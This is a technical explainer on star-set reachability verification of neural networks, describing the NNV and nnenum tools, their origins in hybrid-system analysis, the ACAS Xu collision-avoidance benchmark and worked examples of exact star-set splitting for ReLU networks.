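# Star-set reachability verifiers for neural networks: NNV and nnenum

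## What NNV and nnenum check, and who built them

NNV and nnenum are programs that prove statements about neural networks. NNV (Neural Network Verification) comes from Taylor Johnson's laboratory at Vanderbilt University, and nnenum from Stanley Bak, who now teaches at Stony Brook University. The user gives either program a trained network and a set of inputs. The program computes the network's *reachable set*, which is the set of all outputs the network can produce from those inputs, or computes a somewhat larger set that contains it and takes less time to compute. It then checks whether the computed set overlaps a region the user considers unsafe. Both programs store these sets as star sets, a format that comes from the verification of physical control systems.

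The *NNV* site of Johnson's laboratory, VeriVITAL, gives a small example. A network takes three numbers as input, each between 0.4 and 0.6, so the possible inputs fill a small cube. An output is unsafe if its first component is zero or less. NNV checks whether any point in the cube produces an unsafe output, and returns 1 if none does, 0 if some point does, and 2 if the result is unknown.

The simplest networks for such a question are feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass through a sequence of layers and never loop back. Layer *i* multiplies the previous layer's output vector zᵢ₋₁ by a weight matrix Wᵢ, adds a vector bᵢ, and applies a simple function σ to each entry: zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). In the networks that matter most here, σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. A ReLU neuron is either active, passing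 its input through, or inactive, with output zero. In each state it is linear and so easy to analyze. An *unstable neuron*, whose input can be both negative and positive over the set under analysis, is harder to handle because neither state covers every case.

A toy network shows how narrowing the input range can make unstable neurons stable. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is their sum, which equals |x|. Both neurons are unstable on this interval, and the reachable set is the interval from 0 to 1. When x is between 0.5 and 1, both neurons are stable because ReLU(x) is always active and ReLU(−x) is always inactive, so the network computes x.

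A *property* has two parts, an input set X and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and it holds if the network's output f(x) is in Y for every x in X. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), sets out this formulation. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and Y every output in which the correct label has the highest score. Verifiers usually assume that X is a polytope, a region defined by linear inequalities, and that Y is either a polytope or everything outside one.

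A verifier can prove the property, produce a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y), or return "unknown". A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proven, and *complete* if, given enough time and memory, it proves or disproves every property it supports.

Much of the speed in this field comes from giving up completeness while keeping soundness. An *over-approximation* is a set that contains the true reachable set and possibly more. If this larger set stays clear of the unsafe region, so does the true one. If it touches the unsafe region, the overlap may consist entirely of outputs that the network never produces. In the toy network, suppose a verifier bounds each hidden neuron separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier can conclude only that their sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves that the output stays below 3, but not that it stays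 below 1.5, although it does. When NNV's over-approximation touches the unsafe region, NNV simulates the network on inputs from the set to look for a real counterexample, and returns "unknown" if it finds none (Tran, Yang and colleagues, *NNV*, 2020).

These definitions assume exact arithmetic, which the programs rarely use, so "proven" in this literature usually means proven up to rounding. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented one of the first verifiers to handle networks of practical interest. They computed in floating point because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower, and they added checks on the accumulated rounding error. They wrote that these checks raise confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

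Testing can refute a property with a single bad output, but it can't prove that the property holds, because the inputs form a continuum and sampled outputs alone don't limit what the network does between samples. With five inputs, a grid of a hundred values per input has ten billion points and still leaves gaps. Ruling out violations in those gaps requires a bound on how much the output can change between points. That bound has to come from analyzing the network's weights, as a verifier does.

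### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's standard test problem comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that tells the aircraft (the "ownship") whether and how to turn when another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near. Its developers first used a lookup table that took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a concern for certified flight hardware. They then trained neural networks to imitate the table, which brought the total below 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient for the networks, for the reason above, and used the networks as the case study for Reluplex.

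The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network takes the system's other five inputs and has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in all. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

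Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, φ1 to φ10. Property φ3 states that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. The inequalities for its input set define a five-dimensional box. Katz and colleagues left some upper limits in φ3 open, so the table uses the limits from φ7, which covers nearly the whole operating range.

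| Input | Meaning | Range in φ7 | Range in φ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading (radians) | −π to π | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading (radians) | −π to π | 3.10 to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 |
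| v_int | speed of the intruder (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | 960 to 1,200 |

The unsafe region contains every output whose "clear of conflict" score is less than or equal to each of the other four scores, which gives four linear inequalities. The situation is extreme, since two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds cover 1,800 feet in less than a second.

Reluplex proved φ3 on the 42 networks for which Katz and colleagues had stated it, in a total of just under eight hours. Three years later Tran and colleagues ran NNV on all 45 networks. The exact method found 42 safe and 3 unsafe. The faster over-approximate method, which also uses star sets, proved 29 safe and returned "unknown" for the other 16. The printed results table swaps the labels for safe and unsafe, as the percentages in the text show. If both tools are right, the three unsafe networks must be the ones that Katz and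 colleagues had left out. Those are the networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. With that much time, "clear of conflict" may well be the sensible output, so the violation probably comes from applying the property to cases it wasn't meant for.

Similarly, φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, and Reluplex found counterexamples on 35 networks. Katz and colleagues judged the behavior acceptable because the networks strongly favor repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample shows that the network violates the written property, and a person still has to decide which to change. On φ8, which concerns consistent advice after a weak left turn, the counterexample did reveal a fault in the network. Its output differed from the lookup table, and simulations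 had already found the same discrepancy. None of the ten properties states that the aircraft miss each other. Each constrains one advisory at one moment, while safety also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Reluplex ran out of time on φ7 and on four of the 45 networks for φ1. Katz and colleagues proved that some such failures are unavoidable for any method if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true. They showed that deciding whether some input in X gives a forbidden output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This makes it as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Their proof turns 3-SAT, another problem in that class, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem asks for true-or-false values (1 or 0) that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of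 three terms to be true. A single ReLU neuron can compute one clause: 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if any of the three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. The sum of the results for *n* clauses can reach *n* only if some assignment satisfies them all, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT fast. Sälzer and Lange later proved that the problem remains NP-complete even for the simplest networks, a line of work they continued in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

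Verification is slow because of the unstable neurons. Any problem can be split into two cases, one where a given neuron is active and one where it is inactive. Once every neuron's state is fixed, what remains is a *linear program* (LP), the optimization of a linear function under linear constraints, which solvers handle quickly. But 300 neurons with two states each allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Real problems are far easier than this worst case. Katz and colleagues often found that fixing the states of about a tenth of the neurons determined all the others. Verifiers differ mostly in how they use this to reduce the number of combinations they check.

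Reluplex is one of the methods that treat verification as constraint solving. It writes the whole network and the negation of the property as one system of equations and inequalities, then looks for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists the property holds. During the search, a neuron's input and output may temporarily violate the ReLU function. Reluplex repairs these violations step by step and splits into cases only when repairs keep failing. On eight simple test queries with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex finished them all in under 100 seconds each, while among general-purpose solvers, Gurobi finished three and Z3 and CVC4 finished none.

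Bound propagation takes much less computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, either as plain numbers or as linear functions of the input. The toy calculation that gave 0 to 2 was the crudest form of bound propagation. It went wrong because it did not account for the fact that ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are never both positive. Tools of this kind recover precision by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one again. αβ-CROWN, the most prominent of them, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Duong and colleagues, who develop a rival tool.

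NNV and nnenum are set-based methods. They carry a whole region through the network instead of separate bounds for each neuron, so they keep track of how the neurons depend on one another. In the toy network, the method splits the interval at zero. The output is x on one piece and −x on the other, and it ranges from 0 to 1 on both, which is the exact range. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) explains that for a ReLU network and an input polytope, the exact result is always a union of polytopes. Several LPs then decide whether the union fits inside Y. If it does not, the exact method can return the complete set of inputs that cause the violation, whereas a constraint solver typically returns one. However, the number of pieces can double at every unstable neuron.

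The boundaries between these families are not strict. Liu and colleagues classify NNV as a pure reachability method but nnenum as a combination of reachability and search, because nnenum uses fast over-approximations and splits neurons only when these are inconclusive.

### The people and the tools

Johnson and Bak both received doctorates from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2013, Johnson in electrical and computer engineering and Bak in computer science. Bak then worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory until 2018. Johnson taught at the University of Texas at Arlington before moving to Vanderbilt in 2016. According to his curriculum vitae, he spent the summers of 2014 and 2015 at the Air Force laboratory's site in Rome, New York, working with Bak on verifying hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches between modes. After the Air Force, Bak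 helped run a research consultancy, Safe Sky Analytics. According to Stony Brook University's *Stanley Bak* page, he joined the university in fall 2020 and is now an associate professor.

Hoang-Dung Tran links the two groups. He was Johnson's doctoral student from 2015 to 2020 and the first author of the NNV paper. His thesis won a dissertation award from a technical committee of the IEEE, the engineers' association, "for the application of star sets in the scalable verification of neural networks", according to Vanderbilt University's *Tran receives IEEE cyber-physical systems dissertation award*. He then taught at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and is now an assistant professor at the University of Florida, according to Florida's *Dung Tran* page. With colleagues at Florida and Toyota, he has since built a separate star-set tool. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, distinguishes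 this tool from both NNV and nnenum by its ability to compute probabilities.

NNV and nnenum took shape at about the same time and share authors. Bak is a co-author of the 2020 NNV paper. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, the main paper on nnenum's exact analysis, appeared the same year and is by Bak, Tran, Johnson and Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory. NNV is a MATLAB toolbox. Its developers chose MATLAB partly because engineers design control systems in it and its companion Simulink. The first version covered feed-forward and image networks and networks that control a physical system, and NNV 2.0 added recurrent networks and image segmentation in 2023. The current version, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues describe in *NNV3* (2026), also handles video and graph networks and uncertainty in the weights. nnenum is a Python program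 with a narrower purpose, which is to prove or disprove properties of ReLU networks as fast as possible. In the field's first competition, in the summer of 2020, it beat every other tool on the ACAS Xu networks, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

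## Star sets: from the analysis of hybrid systems to neural networks

The central computation in verifying either a hybrid system or a neural network is finding where a given rule sends a whole set of starting points. Star sets were first used for this in hybrid systems.

### A thermostat as a hybrid automaton

A *hybrid automaton* is a model with discrete modes, each with its own continuous dynamics, and conditions for switching between modes. A thermostat, for example, has two modes, heater on and heater off. Suppose the temperature rises by 1 degree a minute when the heater is on and falls by 1 degree a minute when it is off. The heater stays on while the temperature is below 21 degrees, switches off at 21 or above, and comes on again at 19 or below. The condition for staying in a mode is the mode's *invariant*, and the condition for leaving it is a *guard*.

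Now suppose the heater is on and the starting temperature is anywhere from 18 to 19.5 degrees. A program can advance this whole interval a minute at a time. After one minute it runs from 19 to 20.5, and after two from 20 to 21.5. Temperatures of 21 and above then satisfy the guard and move to the "off" mode, while the rest stay in "on". A minute later the rest have reached 21 to 22 and switch too. The temperature can overshoot 21 because the program checks the guard only once a minute, as a simulation with the same step would. The starting interval has become two sets in the "off" mode, one that arrived at minute 2 and another at minute 3. Each can split again when it cools to 19, so the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of switches.

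The usual remedy is to merge the sets that enter a mode. If the program replaces both arrivals with a single interval from 21 to 22 and discards the arrival times, it allows a temperature of 21.8 at minute 2, which no starting temperature produces. These impossible temperatures carry over into the next mode, where the next merge can add more. Bak and Duggirala (2017) describe a worse case in *HyLAA*, a paper on their tool for hybrid automata. A set of points sweeps along half a circle and may switch modes at any moment. Most tools use convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, so a convex set that covers the whole sweep also covers the middle of the circle, where no point ever goes.

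### Superposition

The thermostat has one variable, so moving an interval means moving its two ends. A box of starting states in *n* dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, or about 268 million for 28 variables, so simulating the system from every corner quickly becomes impractical. Another approach simulates from many sample points and surrounds each run with a tube wide enough to contain the runs from nearby points. When the reachable set passes close to the unsafe region, the tubes must be thin, so covering the starting set takes many of them.

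Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016), in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, needed only *n* + 1 simulations. Their method applies when the dynamics are linear, meaning that the rate of change of the state is a matrix times the state, plus a term that does not depend on the state. The state at time t is then Mx₀ + d, where the matrix M and the vector d depend on t but not on the starting state x₀. Two runs that start at x₀ and x₀ + v end exactly Mv apart, because d cancels. If ξ(x, t) is the state at time t after a start at x, it follows that

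ξ(x₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ, t) = ξ(x₀, t) + α₁v₁′ + … + αₙvₙ′, where vᵢ′ = ξ(x₀ + vᵢ, t) − ξ(x₀, t).

This is the *superposition principle*. One run from the center x₀ and one from each x₀ + vᵢ determine every other run.

Their example is a car with a constant acceleration of 2. Its velocity and position both start between 2 and 4, so the center is (3, 3), with velocity written first. Three runs of two time units each are enough:

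| Start | State at time 2 | Difference from the first run |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (7, 13) | |
| (4, 3) | (8, 15) | (1, 2) |
| (3, 4) | (7, 14) | (0, 1) |

A car that starts at (3 + α₁, 3 + α₂) therefore ends at (7 + α₁, 13 + 2α₁ + α₂). For a start at (3.5, 2), α is (0.5, −1), so the car ends at (7.5, 13), and no fourth simulation is needed. Over the whole box, where α₁ and α₂ each lie between −1 and 1, the final position ranges from 10 to 16. If the starting states fill a disc of radius 1 instead, the condition on α becomes α₁² + α₂² ≤ 1, and the same three simulations can be reused. This works for any starting set with the same center and directions, because only the condition on α changes.

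Numerical simulators make small errors, so Duggirala and Viswanathan assume a simulator that returns a region guaranteed to contain the true state. They show that if no region is wider than ε and each coefficient αᵢ is at most 1/n in absolute value, enlarging the computed set by 3ε on every side makes it an over-approximation.

On a 28-variable helicopter model, their program took 4.8 seconds, while SpaceEx, the established tool, took two minutes. On a 10-variable vehicle platoon model, it took about a third of a second, and SpaceEx did not finish in five minutes. They concluded that their approach was at least ten times faster, but on the water-tank models in the same table it was only about five times faster. They outlined how to extend the method to systems with several modes, but ran the experiments on systems with one.

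### From a thousand variables to a billion

HyLAA applied the method to full hybrid automata. At each time step, it moves the set forward by superposition and uses an LP to check whether any point satisfies a guard. It adds the points that satisfy the guard to a list of sets to follow in the next mode. HyLAA then adds the invariant to the constraints on α, and drops the set once no α satisfies them all.

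The set has to be trimmed to the invariant at every step. Bak and Duggirala show this with a system whose points circle the origin, under an invariant that limits how high they may go. SpaceEx trimmed only at the end, so it counted points as reachable even if they had broken the invariant and then come back down into the permitted region. HyLAA excluded those points by adding constraints. Its final set had 79 constraints, or 25 after it discarded those made redundant by newer ones. Like other tools, HyLAA merges sets at a switch, but when a merged set reaches a guard, it looks for an actual run from the starting set to that guard. If it finds none, it splits the merged set and tries again.

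In the largest test, 38 copies of the helicopter in one model, HyLAA handled 1,065 variables in under 20 minutes. The comparison with SpaceEx is not quite equal, because SpaceEx covers all moments in time, while HyLAA computes the states that a fixed-step simulation could visit and could miss a violation between two steps. HyLAA also treats floating-point results as exact. A neural network has no moments between its layers, so the time-step problem disappears there, but the floating-point problem remains.

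Later that year, Bak and Duggirala (2017) added outside influences such as disturbances and sensor error in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*. They model these as inputs that can take a new value within given limits at every time step. With *m* such inputs, each step adds *m* variables to α and 2*m* constraints, according to *BDD for Complete Characterization of a Safety Violation in Linear Systems* (2023). A model of a module of the International Space Station has three inputs and runs for 4,000 steps, which adds 12,000 variables. Bak and Duggirala avoid most of the extra computation by treating each step's inputs separately. The effect of these inputs adds to the rest of the state, so the largest value of the total in a given direction is the sum of the largest values of its parts. HyLAA solves a small LP for each part, keeps a running sum, and builds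 the full LP only if the sum shows that a violation is possible.

With this method, HyLAA proved a circuit model with 10,914 variables safe in 6 hours and 23 minutes. When the unsafe region was enlarged, it found a violation in 37 minutes. HyLAA also found a violation in a space station model with 271 variables, whose safety limit had been chosen after simulations with constant inputs. The violation uses a sequence of changing inputs 2,742 steps long. A tool that searches for violations by simulation had found none in 2,000 simulations over 4.5 hours.

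*Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017) presents a competing method and argues that the star technique cannot handle uncertain inputs that vary over time and that it needs a formally verified solver. Bak and Duggirala had already answered the first objection for inputs that stay constant within each step. They could answer the second only with evidence that the errors are small. They repeated every violation in a separate high-accuracy simulation, and the final states agreed to within about 0.00002. This check supports the violations but not the "safe" verdicts, which produce no run to repeat.

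Verification then scaled to larger systems by ignoring most of the state. The full matrix M for a system with a million variables would fill about 8 terabytes, but usually only some starting values are uncertain and the safety property concerns only a few quantities. *Numerical Verification of 10000-dimensional Linear Systems 10000x Faster* (Bak, 2018) used this structure, and *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018) developed it further. If the starting set has *i* uncertain directions and the property depends on *o* quantities, a matrix with *o* rows and *i* columns is enough. The program can fill it column by column with *i* simulations or row by row with *o* simulations of a transposed system, and it picks whichever takes fewer simulations. To speed up each simulation, it approximates the system by a much smaller one tailored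 to that run and checks a bound on the error.

A version of the circuit model then took 3.8 seconds. In the billion-variable case, the variables are temperatures on a grid of 1,000 points along each side of a block of material, and the property concerns the temperature at its center. The results table gives 13 hours and 26 minutes, while the text gives about 30 hours. This problem is easier than its size suggests because the only uncertain value is the initial temperature of one heated region. The replicated helicopter is a harder test of uncertainty because each copy adds eight uncertain values. Bak and colleagues reached 76 million variables on that model in 79 minutes, and the LPs had become the slowest step.

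### The star set and its two operations

Superposition carries along a description made up of a center, some directions and a condition on α, which Duggirala and Viswanathan named a generalized star set. They allowed any condition on α, but HyLAA and the neural network tools allow only linear constraints, which LP solvers can handle. With this restriction, a *star set* is the set of points c + Vα, where c is a center, the columns of V are the generators, and α is any vector of *predicate variables* satisfying Pα ≤ q. The first definition allowed at most as many generators as dimensions, but later versions dropped this limit because the extra variables for inputs exceeded it. *Simulation-Based Reachability Analysis for High-Index Large Linear Differential Algebraic Equations* (2018) also drops the separate center and treats it as one more generator, whose predicate variable always equals 1.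 The definition has otherwise stayed the same, and Tumlin and colleagues use it in the current version of NNV.

Two operations do nearly all the work. The first is the affine map x ↦ Wx + b, which is what a network layer does before its activation function. For any point of the star set,

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

The result is a star set with center Wc + b and generators WV. The constraints on α stay as they were.

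The second operation is intersection with the region Hx ≤ g, such as a guard or an unsafe set. Substituting c + Vα for x gives Hc + HVα ≤ g, or

HVα ≤ g − Hc.

These inequalities become extra rows of P and q, while the center and generators stay as they were.

The box [−1, 1]² is a star set with center (0, 0), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and constraints −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. Suppose the layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1 and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and b = (1, 0). The new center is (1, 0) and the new generators are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The box becomes a diamond with corners at (3, 0), (1, 2), (−1, 0) and (1, −2).

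To keep only the part where y₁ ≤ 0, we set H = (1, 0) and g = 0. Then HV = (1, 1) and g − Hc = −1, so the new constraint is α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1. The remaining set is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

Finding the range of a coordinate takes more computation because it requires solving LPs. The largest value of y₂ on the triangle is the largest value of α₁ − α₂ under all five constraints, which is 1, at α = (0, −1). Bounds on each predicate variable alone give 2, because they leave out the new constraint. Checking whether a set is empty also requires an LP. If the cut had been y₁ ≤ −2, the constraint would have been α₁ + α₂ ≤ −3, which no point of the original box satisfies, so the LP would be infeasible.

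The predicate variables keep the same meaning however many time steps or layers the star set passes through. In this example they are the two inputs, so α = (0, −1) is the input that produces the output (0, 1). When a star set overlaps an unsafe region, any α that satisfies the predicate and maps into the overlap gives a counterexample.

### Polyhedra, zonotopes and star sets

A star set with linear constraints is a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, stored in an unusual format. Programs usually store a polyhedron as a list of inequalities, a list of corners, or both. A *zonotope* is a star set in which each predicate variable is constrained only to an interval, so computing the zonotope's bounds requires no optimization.

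| Format | Affine map | Intersection with Hx ≤ g | Range and emptiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedron as inequalities | easy if W has an inverse, otherwise costly | add rows | LPs |
| Polyhedron as corners | multiply every corner | compute new corners | inspect every corner |
| Zonotope | multiply center and generators | the result is rarely a zonotope, so over-approximate | sum absolute values; never empty |
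| Star set | multiply center and generators | add rows | LPs |

Applying an affine map to a set described by inequalities is awkward because the inequalities constrain x, and the result needs constraints on y. In the example, W has an inverse, so x₁ = (y₁ − 1 + y₂)/2 and similarly for x₂, and substituting these into the inequalities is enough. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network turns 5 numbers into 50, so its matrix has no inverse. The program then has to eliminate x from the inequalities or enumerate the set's corners. A star set avoids both because its constraints are always on α.

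Intersecting a zonotope with a half-space does not always give a zonotope, so the result may have to be enclosed in a larger one. With the generators of the diamond, the tightest zonotope around the triangle lets α₁ and α₂ each range from −1 to 0. It includes α = (0, 0), which gives the point (1, 0) and violates the cut's constraint y₁ ≤ 0. Bak and Duggirala describe how tools for hybrid systems convert zonotopes to polytopes and back at each guard, which can add error.

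In return, the range of a zonotope's coordinate can be computed with a single sum. For the diamond, y₁ runs from 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 to 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. On the ACAS Xu property φ3, Tran and colleagues report that NNV's zonotope method finished all 45 networks in 3 seconds but proved only 2 of them safe. The over-approximate star method took 52 seconds and proved 29 safe.

Star sets postpone much of the computation that polyhedra require. Affine maps and intersections take little computation, but the LPs solved later to find ranges grow with each added constraint. Star sets work well when most operations are affine maps and few require computing a range. Hybrid systems fit this pattern, with thousands of time steps and a few guards. Networks fit it less well, because the verifier must check whether each neuron's input can change sign.

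### ReLU neurons as mode switches

A ReLU neuron resembles a small hybrid automaton. Its modes are its active and inactive states, and its guard is the sign of its input. No time passes in either mode, and each mode applies an affine map. A layer of such neurons is one affine map followed by one possible switch per neuron. The triangle in the example is the part of the diamond where the first neuron is inactive, and ReLU flattens it onto the line y₁ = 0.

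Before NNV adopted star sets, Weiming Xiang, Tran and Johnson had built a method on this idea using polyhedra. As Tran and colleagues describe it, the method computes a layer's exact output set by applying the layer's affine map to the input polyhedron and then handling the neurons one at a time. For each unstable neuron, it splits every polyhedron that crosses zero into two and sets the neuron's value to zero in the inactive part.

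The polyhedron method scaled badly because both steps use the operations that polyhedra handle worst. Each layer needs an affine map, usually by a matrix without an inverse. The method also keeps converting between a list of inequalities and a list of corners, and one can be far longer than the other. A box in 50 dimensions has 100 faces and about 10¹⁵ corners. On the ACAS Xu networks, the polyhedron method timed out so often that Tran and colleagues left it out of their comparison. The exact star method follows the same steps but represents sets differently, and it finished checking property φ3 on all 45 networks in 1,371 seconds on four processor cores.

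The polyhedron method also loses information when the network controls a physical system, because it does not track how the control input depends on the system's state. With star sets, the state and control input share the same predicate variables, which preserves this dependence.

The change of format reduces the computation needed for each piece but not the number of pieces, because the exact star method, unlike HyLAA, never merges sets.

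## Exact analysis of a ReLU network by splitting star sets

The exact method computes the reachable set itself, as a list of star sets. Each star covers the inputs that produce one combination of active and inactive neurons. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues published the algorithm in 2019 in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, and NNV's exact method is an improved version of it.

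### One layer at a time

The algorithm begins with the input set as a single star and does the following at every layer, for every star that arrives there.

1. It applies the layer's weights and bias to the center and generators.
2. It finds the smallest and largest input of each neuron over the star, which takes two LPs per neuron.
3. It goes through the neurons one by one. If a neuron's input is never negative, nothing changes. If it is never positive, the algorithm sets that neuron's entry to zero in the center and in every generator. If the neuron is unstable, the algorithm makes two copies of the star. One copy gains the constraint that the input is at least zero and otherwise stays the same. The other gains the opposite constraint, and the algorithm sets the neuron's entry to zero there.
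4. It passes all the resulting stars to the next layer.

Setting an entry to zero is an affine map (multiplication by an identity matrix with one diagonal entry set to zero), so every piece is still a star. Points where the neuron's input is exactly zero fall into both copies, which is harmless because both give the same output. The order in which the algorithm processes a layer's neurons affects the intermediate pieces but not the final set, as Tran, Musau and colleagues pointed out for the earlier polyhedron method in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*.

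After the last layer, the algorithm intersects each star with the unsafe region and solves one LP to check whether the intersection is empty. The property holds if every intersection is empty.

### A network with two neurons

An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its hidden neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its output is y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

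The input star has center (0, 0), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1, so α₁ and α₂ are the two inputs. The affine map gives center (0.5, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1), so z₁ = 0.5 + α₁ + α₂ and z₂ = α₁ − α₂. Solving the LPs gives a range of −1.5 to 2.5 for z₁ and −2 to 2 for z₂, so both neurons are unstable.

Splitting on z₁ gives two stars. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the new constraint is −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0.5, and the center and generators stay the same. Where z₁ ≤ 0, the new constraint is α₁ + α₂ ≤ −0.5, and ReLU sets the first entries of the center and generators to zero, giving center (0, 0) and generators (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both stars contain points with z₂ on either side of zero, so each splits again. In the table, each star's name gives the signs of z₁ and z₂, and all four stars also keep the original box constraints.

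| Star | Added constraints | Center after ReLU | Generators after ReLU | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++ | −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0.5 and −α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 | (0.5, 0) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 0.5 + 2α₁ | 0 to 2.5 |
| +− | −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0.5 and α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0), (1, 0) | 0.5 + α₁ + α₂ | 0 to 2.5 |
| −+ | α₁ + α₂ ≤ −0.5 and −α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | α₁ − α₂ | 0 to 1.5 |
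| −− | α₁ + α₂ ≤ −0.5 and α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The output layer adds the two entries, which gives the formulas for y. The maximum of y is 2.5, which the network reaches at every input with x₁ = 1. None of the four output stars intersects the region y ≥ 2.6, which proves that y stays below 2.6.

### Reading off every unsafe input

Suppose outputs of 2 or more are unsafe. On star ++, the extra constraint is 0.5 + 2α₁ ≥ 2, or α₁ ≥ 0.75. On +−, it is α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.5. On −+, it is α₁ − α₂ ≥ 2, which is infeasible because α₁ − α₂ is at most 1.5 on that star. On −−, it is 0 ≥ 2, which is also infeasible.

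Since α₁ and α₂ are still the inputs, the remaining constraints describe the unsafe inputs directly. Star ++ contributes the quadrilateral with corners (0.75, −1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Star +− contributes the triangle with corners (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1). Together they contain exactly the inputs that violate the property, about 13 percent of the input square.

Exact analysis can recover every unsafe input of any ReLU network because a given assignment of the predicate variables corresponds to the same input at every layer. Tran and colleagues state as a theorem that the complete set of unsafe inputs is a union of stars, each with the center and generators of the input set and the constraints of one final star after its intersection with the unsafe region.

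A method that stored only outputs would lose this information. In the example, the possible outputs are the interval from 0 to 2.5. Star ++ covers all of it, so the other three stars add no outputs, but without them the triangle of unsafe inputs would be missing. After each split, the polyhedron method checks whether one piece lies inside the other and, if so, deletes the inner one, which saves work but loses the inputs that led there.

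The 2019 paper demonstrates the theorem on an ACAS Xu network, using a made-up property that is violated when the "clear of conflict" score is at least 15.8 and the "strong right" score is at most 15.09. The network's reachable set had 421 stars, of which 60 touched the unsafe region. Constructing the set of all unsafe inputs from these took only 0.99 seconds because the reachable set was already available. In these experiments, computing the reachable set took about 95 percent of the total time on average, so a user can check further properties on the same inputs with little extra computation. Tran and colleagues note that random simulation can often find one unsafe input just as easily. The complete set has other uses, such as showing how large the faulty region is or generating examples for retraining.

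### How the number of stars grows

Each unstable neuron can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ of them. The difficulty is this growth, since each star stays manageable. The number of predicate variables stays the same through every layer, and each split adds one constraint to each resulting star. For an ACAS Xu network and a box of inputs, a star has 5 variables and at most 310 constraints.

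In practice there are far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ star sets. For property φ3, where the intruder approaches head-on, the 2020 NNV paper by Tran and colleagues lists counts for the 45 networks that range from 88 to 70,631.

Part of the explanation is geometric, since three lines can cut a plane into at most seven regions. Suppose the two-neuron network had a third hidden neuron with z₃ = x₁. The line x₁ = 0 would pass through the regions of stars ++, +− and −+, but not that of −−, where x₁ is at most −0.25, so there would be seven stars instead of eight.

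Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, built a general result on this fact. In a network with one hidden layer, the boundary between a neuron's active and inactive states is a hyperplane in the input space (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three). By a standard theorem, N hyperplanes in n dimensions create at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

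regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. With two inputs and ten neurons, the limit is 56 regions instead of 1,024. With five inputs and 50 neurons, the size of the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, it is about 2.4 million instead of 10¹⁵.

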